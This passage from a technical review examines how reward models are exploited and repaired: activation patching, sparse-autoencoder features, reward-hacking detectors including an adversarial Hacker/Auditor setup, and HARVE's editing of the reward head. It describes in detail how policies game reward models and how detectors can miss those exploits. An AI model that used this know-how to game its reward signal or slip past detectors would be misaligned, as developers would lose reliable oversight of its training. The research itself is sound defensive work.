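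The likely cause is that the two responses have different lengths. Reward-lens swaps a component's output at every position from the first token to the end of the shorter sequence. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its original output. The head reads only that token, so swapping the last MLP has no effect. If the preferred response is shorter, its last token receives an output from partway through the other response.

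Early layers have the opposite problem, because swapping the first MLP's output mixes activations from unrelated words. The two responses share a prompt, so the activations match at those positions. After the prompt, the swap combines one word's embedding with the MLP's output for a different word, and every later layer has to process the mixture. Replacing *all* the activations with those from the other response would change the score by exactly the gap between the two responses' scores, which averages 6.4 points on the helpfulness pairs. A 30-point change from swapping one MLP's output suggests that the swap disrupted the reward model instead of isolating the cause of its preference.

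Other patching experiments avoid this. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes pairs with different token counts, and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* fixes the length of its prompts and the positions of the names. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend pairs that differ in one narrow respect, because patching can only find components that deal with the difference. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that changing the corruption method or the metric can lead to different conclusions, and gives tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model outside its normal range.

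The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence about reward models. The three-component example shows that attribution and total effects can differ, but Nadaf's experiment doesn't establish how much they differ in Skywork.

A better experiment could start by swapping outputs only at the last token, which always has a counterpart in the other response. For earlier positions, it could replace an invented case citation with a real one of the same number of tokens and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. Any component whose swap changed the score would then be responding to the citation. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes using patching to confirm which parts of a reward model handle rare cases, but it is a position paper with no experiments.

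### ArmoRM's changing direction

ArmoRM complicates even the first step of the argument. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained its 19 linear outputs to predict ratings for objectives such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code style. An output may not measure the objective it is named after. A small gating network uses the prompt to assign the objectives non-negative weights that add up to 1.

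Most of the 19 objectives were strongly correlated with verbosity. To correct for this, the developers subtract a multiple of the verbosity output from each objective, chosen so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. If w_k is the weight vector for objective k, g_k(x) its weight for prompt x, and λ_k its verbosity penalty, the direction that determines the score is

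w(x) = Σ g_k(x)(w_k − λ_k w_verbosity)

The direction w(x) depends only on the prompt, so for two responses to the same prompt, the score gap is still the dot product of w(x) with the difference in hidden states. Reward-lens, however, uses the plain average of the 19 vectors, without the gate or the penalty.

Suppose there are two objectives, with vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), and no penalty. If a math prompt gets weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a safety prompt gets the reverse, their directions are (1.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.8). The cosine between these directions is only 0.22, but their average, (1, 1), has a cosine of 0.78 with each. A feature could raise the reward a lot on math prompts and barely change it on safety prompts, and the average direction would not show the difference.

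The approximation could account for several of Nadaf's findings about ArmoRM. Preferences appear to form earlier than in Skywork, at average depths of 0.64 to 0.78, but with a standard deviation of up to 0.34. Nadaf attributes this to the multi-objective design. It could also result from projecting onto a direction that the model doesn't use, since a small final difference makes the halfway point easy to reach by chance. Correctness has both the smallest average difference and the most variable depth.

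The ratio of slope to cosine also varies in ArmoRM, from 0.046 for agreement to 0.102 for confidence. One would expect this if the cosines use the average direction and the slopes come from the model's actual score.

Nadaf also points out that ArmoRM's slopes are only about 1% as large as Skywork's. Most of that difference comes from the scale of the rewards. The average gap on helpfulness pairs is 6.4 points in Skywork and 0.08 in ArmoRM. Moving one unit along the helpfulness direction changes the reward by 13% of that gap in Skywork and 10% in ArmoRM. The difference is larger for agreement, at 16% and 4%, but still far less than a hundredfold.

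### From a component to a repair

Even if a well-controlled experiment found the component that makes a reward model favour invented citations, removing it might not help. Another component could take over its role, or the model might also need the original component for other things. The first MLP is the extreme case, since almost everything later in the network depends on it. A large effect from swapping it is therefore no reason to remove it.

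Research on editing facts in language models suggests that finding the layers a model uses to recall a fact does not reliably show which layers to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words. It measured how much each layer contributed to recalling a fact and how well edits to that layer worked. Across layers, the correlation between the two was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well across a much broader range of layers than the ones that mattered most for recall.

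Removing a feature's direction from the reward head avoids this problem, because the edit relies only on the first step of the argument, which is exact, and works no matter which component wrote the feature.

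## Finding exploitable features with sparse autoencoders and other detectors

To remove a feature from the reward head, researchers need to know its direction. Liu et al. and Fein et al. estimated directions only for flaws they already knew about. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can start without a particular flaw in mind. The autoencoder learns thousands of directions from a large collection of hidden states, and researchers then work out which ones raise the score and what they represent.

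### The price of a feature

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state into a long list of activations, f_1, f_2 and so on, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by a fixed direction d_i and adds up the results to approximate the hidden state:

h = Σ f_i d_i + c + e

Here c is a constant vector and e is the error, the part of the hidden state that the approximation misses. Training makes e small while keeping the list sparse, either by penalising large activations or by setting all but the k largest to zero. The list usually has several times as many entries as the hidden state, in the hope that each entry will represent one recognisable thing, such as an apology or a case citation.

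With a linear reward head, the score splits up in the same way:

r = Σ f_i (w_r·d_i) + w_r·e + constant

The product w_r·d_i is the number of points that one unit of the feature's activation adds to the score, and it is the same for every response. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) uses these products to break a score down into contributions, one per active feature.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned three directions for the toy reward model with w_r = (2, 1). The gold hidden state is (1.0, 0.2) and the hacked one is (0.7, 1.2).

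| Feature | Direction | Price | Activation, gold | Activation, hacked | Effect on score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct law | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | +0.10 |
| Authoritative tone | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Case citation | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.4 | 0 | 1.25 | +0.50 |

The effects add up to 0.4, the difference in reward between the two answers. The citation feature adds the least reward per unit of activation but has the largest effect, because its activation changes the most. A list of the features that add the most reward per unit could therefore omit the one responsible for the reward model's error.

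The hacked answer's hidden state can also be broken down into exactly 0.7 units of correct law plus 1.2 units of tone, with no citation feature. This version also uses two features and gives the same score of 2.6, but the hacked answer's lead now comes from tone, and correctness falls instead of rising slightly. Which version researchers get depends on how they trained the autoencoder, and they can't tell from the reward per unit of each feature which one describes the model better.

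The error term can also matter more than its size suggests. In the toy model, an error of (0.2, 0.1) shifts the score by 0.5 points, more than the whole gap between the answers. An error of (0.1, −0.2) has the same length and doesn't affect the score. An ordinary autoencoder's loss treats the two errors as equally bad. Beigi and colleagues add a second term to theirs, where ĥ is the approximation of h:

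L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(w_r·h − w_r·ĥ)²

The new term penalises errors along the reward head, so the features' contributions add up to nearly the right score. It doesn't determine how to divide that score among them, since both breakdowns of the toy example have zero error.

### When the features come from an earlier layer

A feature's effect on the reward can be calculated exactly only at the final hidden state, where autoencoders may work badly. In an early project, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs (2024) used autoencoders with 32,000 features at each of six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The autoencoders at later layers had worse training metrics, and their features were generally harder to interpret.

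For features in earlier layers, Riggs measured the effect on the score directly by deleting each feature and running the remaining layers. Riggs tested only 300 of the 32,000 features this way, chosen with a fast linear approximation, because testing them all would have taken about 100 times as long.

Some of the features that affected the score were crude. Features for repeated text, "I don't know" and pieces of web addresses lowered it. In one response, deleting the "I don't know" feature raised the score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features raised the score when a response said the user was right or contained "Thank you. No problem!" That phrase increased the score of a correct answer about the capital of France without adding any information.

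But deleting features often closed only part of a gap in score. Answers with invented web addresses scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris, even after Riggs deleted the five most important web-address features. Features for film titles and famous names also appeared to affect the score, but Riggs couldn't exploit them by writing new text.

A reader of the post then ran a text search on the training data. Among pairs in which only one response contained "https://", that response was rejected in 940 cases and preferred in 199, which probably explains the penalty. Another reader asked whether autoencoders were any better than reading high-scoring answers and editing them to test a guess. Riggs replied that an edit can change several things at once (shortening an answer may also remove its final full stop), whereas features help to isolate the effect. The argument is reasonable, but Riggs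 didn't compare the two methods.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the problem of later layers by cutting them off. Their model, SARM, starts with the lower half of a Llama 3 language model. They train an autoencoder on the hidden states at the cut, freeze its encoder and put a linear head directly on the activations. The score is then

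r = Σ w_i f_i

and the price of each feature is simply its weight in the head. In the version built from an 8B model, 192 of 65,536 features can be active at once, so each score has at most 192 contributions.

This design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an 8B Skywork model that kept all its layers. A version with a randomly initialised layer in place of the trained encoder scored 68.4, so the trained features help the model judge answers, though they may still be hard to interpret.

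Freezing the encoder also doesn't keep the features' meanings fixed. Zhang and colleagues continue to train the layers below it on preference pairs, and these layers can learn to activate an existing feature on different inputs. For example, they could learn to activate the "mathematics" feature on confident answers if that reduces the training loss. Zhang and colleagues named the features once this training was finished, which helps, but comparing what activates each feature before and after training would show how much its meaning changed.

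### Deciding which features are exploits

Some features should raise a reward model's score because they represent good qualities in a response. To find the features that shouldn't raise it, researchers need further information about which responses are good.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, get this from ordinary preference labels. They trained reward models with 1B and 3B parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then trained an autoencoder on hidden states three-quarters of the way through each model. For every feature, they add up the activations on chosen responses (A⁺) and on rejected ones (A⁻) and compute

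s = (A⁺ − A⁻) / (A⁺ + A⁻ + C)

The constant C stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the safety relevance of the features with the largest positive or negative scores, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the top rating.

To test these features, they ranked the training pairs by how strongly the features marked the chosen response as safer, flipped the labels of the top 5%, and trained new reward models on the altered data. The table compares these models' accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench with that of models trained after flipping random pairs or the pairs with the largest score gaps.

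| Labels flipped | 1B, safety | 1B, chat | 3B, safety | 3B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| Random 5% | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| Largest score gaps | 77.7% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| Chosen by safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Flipping the pairs selected using the features damaged safety judgments the most and left chat accuracy intact. When Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rank the pairs instead, flipping the top 5% barely changed the 1B model's safety accuracy (91.9%). The features are evidently good for finding the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety.

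That finding is about training data and doesn't show that the original reward model computes its score from those 32 features. A smaller experiment tested this more directly by multiplying one safety feature's activation by five. This raised the scores of chosen responses by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and only 0.02 points in 20 chat pairs. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one feature.

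The evidence that this method can repair a reward model is also weaker than the evidence that it can damage one. Dropping the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the 1B model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the 3B model. But 4% was the best of five settings, and the 1B model's accuracy varied between 91.2% and 93.0% with random removal.

Comparing chosen with rejected responses can't expose a bias in the preference labels. If annotators tend to choose confident answers, a confidence feature will be more active in chosen responses and get a positive s, just like a feature for correctness.

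*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song et al., 2025) adds labels for correctness. It studies process reward models, which score each step of a solution, here to a math problem. One such model gave 0.973 to a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5. The paper labels a step as hacked if it is mathematically wrong but scores highly, and labels all other steps as normal. It then uses a t-test to find features whose average activation differs between the two groups.

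The adjustment sets the selected features to each of a range of typical values, runs the rest of the model each time, and averages the resulting scores, giving common values more weight. If the score were linear in a feature with coefficient p, that feature would add the same amount to every step's score, p times its average activation, so the ranking would be the same as if the feature had been deleted. The adjustment differs from deletion only because the later layers aren't linear.

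Song and colleagues used the adjusted scores to choose among partial solutions during a search. Averaged over two reward models and three policies, the share of problems solved rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH (competition problems) and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K (grade-school problems). Accuracy improved in all 12 combinations of reward model, policy and dataset, so the adjustment seems to help.

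It is less clear that changing the selected features helps by removing exploits. The normal group includes both correct steps and low-scoring wrong steps, so a feature can differ between the groups because it tracks errors, high scores or difficult problems. Comparing hacked steps only with correct steps that scored equally high would rule out high scores as the explanation. Song and colleagues showed that changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect, but most features in a large autoencoder probably matter little to the score. Features that affect the score as much as the selected ones would make a better control.

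The labels and the features also have problems. The paper's appendix gives two more examples of hacking, but both are correct solutions. According to the accompanying text, one wrongly treats two lines as perpendicular and the other drops a minus sign, but neither error appears in the printed steps. This could be a mistake in preparing the figure, but the method relies on people labelling such steps correctly. About 3,600 features were active at a time in the one layer for which the paper plots this number, compared with 64 in SAFER. The hidden state has only 4,096 entries, so the autoencoder hardly simplifies it.

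Beigi and colleagues' method, IR3, requires 100 to 500 examples of each known kind of hacking. They calculate each feature's average contribution to the score on these examples, subtract its average on ordinary responses, and divide by its standard deviation on the ordinary responses. They flag a feature if the result is above 2 and its contribution on the hacked examples is positive. Comparing against ordinary responses avoids flagging a feature such as helpfulness just because it always contributes a lot. For a reward that favored long answers, the method flagged 22 features. Based on GPT-4o's descriptions, these fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding.

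In the length experiment, the contribution of the flagged features separated hacked responses from others with an AUC of 0.88. Response length alone gave 0.79, so much of the signal was available without an autoencoder. The flagged features had a larger advantage for excessive refusals, where they reached 0.86 compared with 0.63 for a simple rule.

IR3, though, takes its features from a reconstruction of the reward model rather than the original. The method is for cases where researchers have only the language model before and after reinforcement learning. They train a new network to tell the two models' answers apart and treat its score as a reconstruction of the reward. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and real scores was 0.81 to 0.89. Two networks can rank answers similarly while representing them differently, so researchers couldn't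 edit the original reward head by removing a direction flagged in the reconstruction.

### Whether the names are right

People can't review thousands of features by hand, so these projects use GPT-4o to describe many of them based on the text that activates them. Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's safety ratings with human ratings for 500 random features. The ratings were identical more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points on a five-point scale.

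A feature can be relevant to safety, however, even if its description is wrong. The top-ranked feature in SAFER has a score of +0.59, so it is more active in the chosen, generally safer responses. Yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. The feature more likely responds to the topic of harm, which comes up both when a response refuses a request and when it complies. Removing the feature because of its description might make the reward model worse at recognising refusals.

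SARM has a similar case, a positively weighted feature labeled "ethical considerations" that activates on advice about privacy but also on a stock invitation to ask more questions. If the feature partly represents polite closing lines, its positive weight is less reassuring than the label suggests. Checking a feature's description would require testing whether the feature distinguishes new text that fits the description from matched text that doesn't.

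ArmoRM's 19 outputs had names from the start. An informal audit tested whether each output, used alone, agreed with people's choices, and the results depended heavily on the dataset. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, only one output reached the 65% pass mark, and the helpfulness output agreed with people 43% of the time. On RewardBench, 17 of the 19 outputs passed.

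But agreement with people's choices doesn't show whether the verbosity output measures verbosity. If people preferred the less verbose response in 61% of pairs, a perfect measure of verbosity would agree with them 39% of the time, the same rate as in the audit's results on the Anthropic data. The audit also included a better test, using HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for five qualities. The test used pairs that differed clearly in one quality and by at most one point in the others. The verbosity output scored the more verbose response higher in 95% of 200 pairs, and the complexity output scored the more complex response higher in 86% of 35 pairs.

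The helpfulness output was right on only 67% of 200 pairs that differed in helpfulness. The outputs that the audit called safety and engagement did slightly better on the same pairs, at 71% and 72%. The helpfulness output may therefore be closer to a measure of general quality, while the name "verbosity" seems accurate.

Some of the audit's labels appear to be wrong, since ArmoRM's developers list no objective called engagement, relevance or depth. The results for verbosity, complexity and helpfulness are more reliable because those names match listed objectives. However, ArmoRM's training data included an earlier version of HelpSteer with the same five rating categories, so this was a fairly easy test.

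### Detecting exploits without naming them

A developer who only wants to know whether an answer exploits the reward model may not need named features. A second network can take the same hidden state as the reward head and use information that the head discards. In the toy model, a good answer with correctness 1.0 and tone 0.6 scores 2.6, and so does a hacked answer with correctness 0.7 and tone 1.2. Correctness minus tone is 0.4 for the good answer and −0.5 for the hacked one, so a detector could use this difference to separate them.

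*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, February 2026) introduces such a detector, called the Auditor, which estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. The Auditor is trained against a Hacker, a language model that learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model while getting high probabilities from the Auditor. As the Hacker changes its methods, the Auditor trains on the new answers and on a stored set of older ones it failed to detect.

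The Auditor's genuine examples are preferred answers from an ordinary preference dataset, checked against a measure of correctness for the task. For its exploit examples, nobody labels the Hacker's answers by hand. Each one gets a suspicion score from two quantities:

- The excess reward, G, is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. It is 0 if the Hacker's answer doesn't outscore the preferred one.
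- The alignment, C, is a cosine between two changes in hidden state, from the rejected answer to the preferred one and from the rejected answer to the Hacker's.

The suspicion score is (1 − C)G. Suppose the rejected, preferred and Hacker's answers score 1, 2 and 3.5, so G is 1.5. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred answer does, and its suspicion score is 0.15. If C is 0.2, the suspicion score is 1.2, and the answer is likely to become an exploit example.

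This rule can produce both false positives and false negatives. An answer that is better than the preferred one in some new way will also have a high score and a low cosine, so the rule would mistake it for a hack. If the preferred answer was more confident than the rejected one, an answer that exaggerates confidence can have a high cosine and look genuine. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss failures that lie along the preferred direction.

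Their main test used 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high reward scores.

| Method | Average for genuine answers | Average for exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The small difference in reward results from how the answers were selected. The Auditor's large difference shows that the hidden states of the two groups differ in ways that the reward head barely uses.

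However, the two groups also have different authors, since the genuine answers come from the preference dataset and the Auditor's exploit examples come from the Hacker. Fein and colleagues found that a reward model's hidden states contain information about which language model a text resembles, so the Auditor could do well partly by recognising the Hacker's style. An Auditor trained on *all* the Hacker's answers as exploit examples, without the suspicion score, still had an average AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.82 for the full method. Testing the Auditor on genuine and exploitative answers that both came from the Hacker would show how much of its performance depends on style.

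The separation is also hard to judge from the answers that the paper plots, because few of those in the high-scoring region are genuine. In that region, the plot for code tasks has 303 exploits and two genuine answers, and the length plot has 109 exploits and ten genuine answers.

Because Beigi and colleagues used C to select the training examples, the Auditor might have learned a different shortcut, measuring only alignment with the preferred direction. They ruled this out with a test set in which genuine answers had low alignment and exploits had high alignment. A detector that used only the preferred direction fell from an AUC of 0.64 to 0.43, while the full Auditor fell only from 0.82 to 0.79.

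Two of the paper's accuracy measures for sycophancy can't describe the same test set. Among high-scoring answers, the error rates are 6.8% for one kind of mistake and 8.6% for the other. Any detector with those error rates has an AUC of at least 0.932 × 0.914, or 0.85, but the reported AUC is 0.82. The Auditor must therefore have done worse on some other set of answers than on the high-scoring ones.

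### Quality, completeness and unfamiliar exploits

A detector that separates good answers from bad ones may be using something simpler than quality. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (August 2026), Nagilla, Manta and colleagues show how this can happen. They used the hidden states of an ordinary Llama model, not a reward model, to examine answers from reinforcement learning policies. The results are therefore a caution about the method, not evidence about reward models.

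Nagilla and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems, then selected the features that differed between the two groups. On those features, the groups formed two clear clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (scores near 1 mean tight, separate clusters, and scores near 0 mean overlapping ones). With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. The 0.79 is circular in the same way as the fooled-pair cosines, because Nagilla and colleagues measured it on the examples they had used to choose the features.

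The groups differed largely in form. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward answers and 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only the length, the presence of a box and whether the reasoning section was closed had an AUC of 0.70, although this varied a lot between parts of the data. A classifier based on words and short phrases had an AUC of 0.75 on held-out answers. A general-purpose autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't separate the groups into clusters.

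The same concern applies to detectors for reward models. A feature that is more active on hacked answers may track their topic, their format or whether they are finished. Beigi and colleagues compared the Auditor with GPT-4 reading the text, a useful baseline, but not with a simple text classifier trained on the same examples. RewardHackBench's matched legal pairs would be a harder test, because topic and length would be unlikely to explain how a detector separated them.

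Detectors may also fail on kinds of exploit they weren't trained on. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length bias detected the other fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of these and code gaming, where a model cheats on programming tests, was not much better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62. Training against a Hacker helps the Auditor detect new versions of an exploit, but the Hacker finds only exploits that work on the prompts it is given.

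This limitation is stricter for IR3, which needs labelled examples of each kind of hacking before it can flag any features. An autoencoder without such labels can still find unexpected features, such as Riggs's web-address features. Someone then has to look at each one and decide whether the reward model is scoring it wrongly.

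## Removing the directions by editing the reward head

A developer who knows a feature's direction in the final hidden state can cancel its effect on the score by changing only the reward head, which is a single vector. HARVE, the repair method that Liu and colleagues published with RewardHackBench in June 2026, does this with hacking directions estimated from fooled pairs. The method needs no further training, and the edited reward model takes no more compute to run than the original.

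### The edit

HARVE starts from three or four hacking directions for each reward model, one per target subcategory, and edits the head in four steps:

1. Make the directions the columns of a matrix V.
2. Compute its singular value decomposition, V = UΣQᵀ. The columns of U have length 1, are at right angles to each other, and span the hacking subspace.
3. Form P = UUᵀ, the matrix that projects any vector onto that subspace.
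4. Replace the head with w_new = w_r − αPw_r, where α is the edit strength.

The decomposition matters because hacking directions overlap. Suppose two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and w_r has a dot product of 1 with each. Subtracting both projections from w_r would remove the shared part twice and leave a dot product of 1 − 1 − 0.9 = −0.9 with each direction. Using P with α = 1 makes both dot products 0.

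Fein and colleagues null directions in the hidden state and don't touch the head, but with a linear head the two edits always give the same score. Nulling replaces h with h − αPh, so the score becomes

w_r·(h − αPh) + b = w_r·h − α w_r·(Ph) + b

= w_r·h − α (Pw_r)·h + b

= w_new·h + b

The second line follows because P is symmetric and can therefore move from one side of a dot product to the other. The result holds for every response and every α, but only at the final hidden state. So with the same directions and α, HARVE and nulling are the same method. In practice, they differ in how they estimate the directions and how large an α they use.

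At α = 1, the edited head is also the closest vector to w_r that is orthogonal to every hacking direction. HARVE can therefore be seen as a very restricted form of retraining that changes the head as little as possible while satisfying three or four constraints.

### What the edit strength does

If v is one of the hacking directions, it already lies in the subspace, so Pv = v. Then

w_new·v = w_r·v − α(Pw_r)·v = w_r·v − α w_r·(Pv) = (1 − α) w_r·v

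The average score gap over a subcategory's fooled training pairs is w_r·v times a fixed length, so the edit multiplies this gap by 1 − α as well. At α = 1 the gap is zero, so the hacked and gold answers in these pairs score the same on average.

Even when the average is zero, some individual pairs will still favor the hacked answer. He et al. make a similar point about erasing a concept. Even after two groups' average hidden states are made equal, a linear score can still rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance.

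Liu and colleagues chose strengths from 1.10 to 2.50. At these strengths 1 − α is negative, so the edited head penalises the hacking directions instead of ignoring them. If hacked answers outscored gold answers by an average of 4 points in a subcategory's fooled training pairs, gold answers would lead by an average of 1 point after an edit with α = 1.25, and by 6 points with α = 2.5.

The toy reward model shows the same thing. Its head is (2, 1). In the one pair it misranks, the gold answer is at (1.0, 0.2) and the hacked answer is at (0.7, 1.2).

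| Edit strength | Weight on correctness | Weight on tone | Gold score | Hacked score | Hacked answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 2.60 | +0.40 |
| 1 | 2.11 | 0.63 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 2.14 | 0.54 | 2.25 | 2.15 | −0.10 |
| 2.5 | 2.28 | 0.08 | 2.29 | 1.69 | −0.60 |

At a strength of 1.25, the head still gives tone a positive weight, but it penalises an answer that is much more authoritative in tone and slightly less correct, as in the fooled pair. Above about 2.73, the weight on tone turns negative, and the head would score the less authoritative of two equally correct answers higher. Liu and colleagues tried strengths up to 3 and found that large values eventually made performance worse.

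The models whose hacking directions are least aligned with the head have the highest strengths. RM-Mistral has an average cosine of 0.10 and a strength of 2.50, and FsfairX has 0.11 and 1.75. The smaller InternLM2 model and the older Skywork 8B model have the largest cosines (0.52 and 0.29) and the lowest strength, 1.10. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between cosine and strength is about −0.8. This makes sense because removing a small component of the head barely changes any scores, so only a large strength α can change which answer wins.

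When a direction is strongly aligned with the reward head, the edit changes the head drastically, even at a low strength. One of the smaller InternLM2 model's directions has a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the head, so removing it removes at least 46% of the head's squared length.

### Results on RewardHackBench

The table gives gold-preference rates before and after the edit. The target column covers the subcategories that supplied the hacking directions, and the non-target column covers the rest of RewardHackBench. Liu and colleagues also trained two models for comparison, and the fine-tuning column gives the better model's rate on the target subcategories.

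| Reward model | α | Target | Target, fine-tuned | Non-target | RM-Bench, hard setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 58.4 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 62.5 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 54.3 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 76.9 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
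| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 84.5 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 71.5 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 8B (older) | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 73.6 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 75.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |
| Mean | | 62.3 → 86.2 | 69.6 | 79.9 → 80.9 | 56.4 → 61.7 |

The target rates in Liu and colleagues' results table rise by an average of 24.0 points, but their text gives 21.1. The text also gives a lead over fine-tuning of 13.7 points and a gain on RM-Bench of 2.4, while the table gives 16.6 and 5.3. The text may describe an earlier run. The table's figures are probably the ones to use, since they at least correspond to whole numbers of pairs (85.5% is 230 of 269).

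A more important discrepancy is in the non-target rate. According to the text, it improved in all eight models, but it fell in three: GRM by 0.4 points, the older Skywork model by 1.6 and the larger InternLM2 model by 1.9. These losses are small and the average still rose by a point, so the edit mostly spares the other subcategories, though it doesn't reliably improve them.

The target gains are far too large to be noise. In the 0.6B Skywork model, the gold answer won 143 of 269 target pairs before the edit and 230 after it. The test pairs weren't used to estimate the directions, so these results avoid the circularity that affects the fooled-pair cosines. Part of the gain probably comes from going past α = 1. When Liu and colleagues removed the whole hacking directions in an ablation, the target rates rose by only 16.7 points. They don't state the α they used there, but if it was 1, the penalty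 accounts for about 7 of the 24 points.

Results on the reasoning category show how much information in the hidden state the original head misused. The category consists of 70 burden-inversion pairs and 70 missing-elements pairs. Before the edit, FsfairX ranked all the burden-inversion pairs and 40 of the missing-elements pairs correctly. After the edit, it ranked 132 of the 140 pairs correctly, which must include at least 62 missing-elements pairs. The edit didn't change the transformer, so its hidden states for complete and incomplete answers must already have differed consistently enough for the edited head to separate them.

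That difference may not be the missing element, however. GPT-5-mini produced every hacked legal answer by rewriting a gold one, and the rewriting may leave traces in the hidden state regardless of which flaw it adds. With α above 1, an edited head could do well by penalising those traces. A simple control would be to have GPT-5-mini rewrite gold answers without adding a flaw. If the edited head scored these harmless rewrites lower than the originals, part of the gain would come from penalising GPT-5-mini's rewriting itself.

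The LLMBar pairs test whether the edit's effect transfers beyond the legal rewrites, because they come from a different source and weren't used to derive the directions. On the off-topic pairs, where the worse answer responds to a different prompt or instruction, the gold-preference rate rose by 5.7 points on average. Most of that gain came from RM-Mistral (+18.1), the 0.6B Skywork model (+16.8) and FsfairX (+8.9). On the pairs where polished writing hides errors, the average fell by 1.1 points, and the rates for the older Skywork model and the larger InternLM2 model each fell by 4.7. The effect therefore transfers in part, but the edit doesn't make the models generally more resistant to polished writing.

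As with agreement with users, RewardHackBench can't detect overcorrection on citations. A head that penalised every citation would still get the tenant pair right. This matters more when α is above 1, because the head then penalises citations rather than ignoring them. It would help to add pairs in which the better answer cites a real, relevant case and the worse one leaves it out.

### RM-Bench and the choice of strength

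To check for side effects outside law, Liu and colleagues used the hard setting of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the correct one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem it tests with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. An 8B reward model gave the correct answer, which mentions quantum superposition, a score of 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

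RM-Mistral accounts for much of HARVE's average gain on this test. It rose by 20.7 points, and without it the average gain falls from 5.3 points to 3.1. The averages also hide losses in particular domains:

| Reward model | Chat | Code | Math | Safety, should refuse | Safety, should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral 7B | +37.2 | +24.0 | +22.1 | +5.6 | +24.6 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | +32.6 | +20.9 | −7.4 | +0.6 | −3.2 |
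| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | +23.5 | −7.0 | +3.3 | +7.0 | +10.4 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | −4.4 | +12.3 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −5.5 |

GRM's accuracy in math dropped from 36.2% to 28.9%. Its overall accuracy rose by only 3.6 points despite large gains in chat and code, because the reported averages weight each domain by its number of prompts, and math supplies 529 of the 1,327 prompts while chat supplies only 129. Whether the edit was worthwhile depends on whether the user needs GRM to judge math.

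It is also unclear how independent a check RM-Bench is. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues say that they chose α using only the development split of RewardHackBench, which has 79 pairs. Elsewhere they say that they chose it to do well on the target subcategories while preserving performance on RM-Bench, and the curves they used plot both. If RM-Bench did guide the choice, its results can't show that the edit is harmless on unseen data. Tuning one number per model leaves little room for overfitting, but the procedure would still have avoided any α that greatly lowered performance on RM-Bench.

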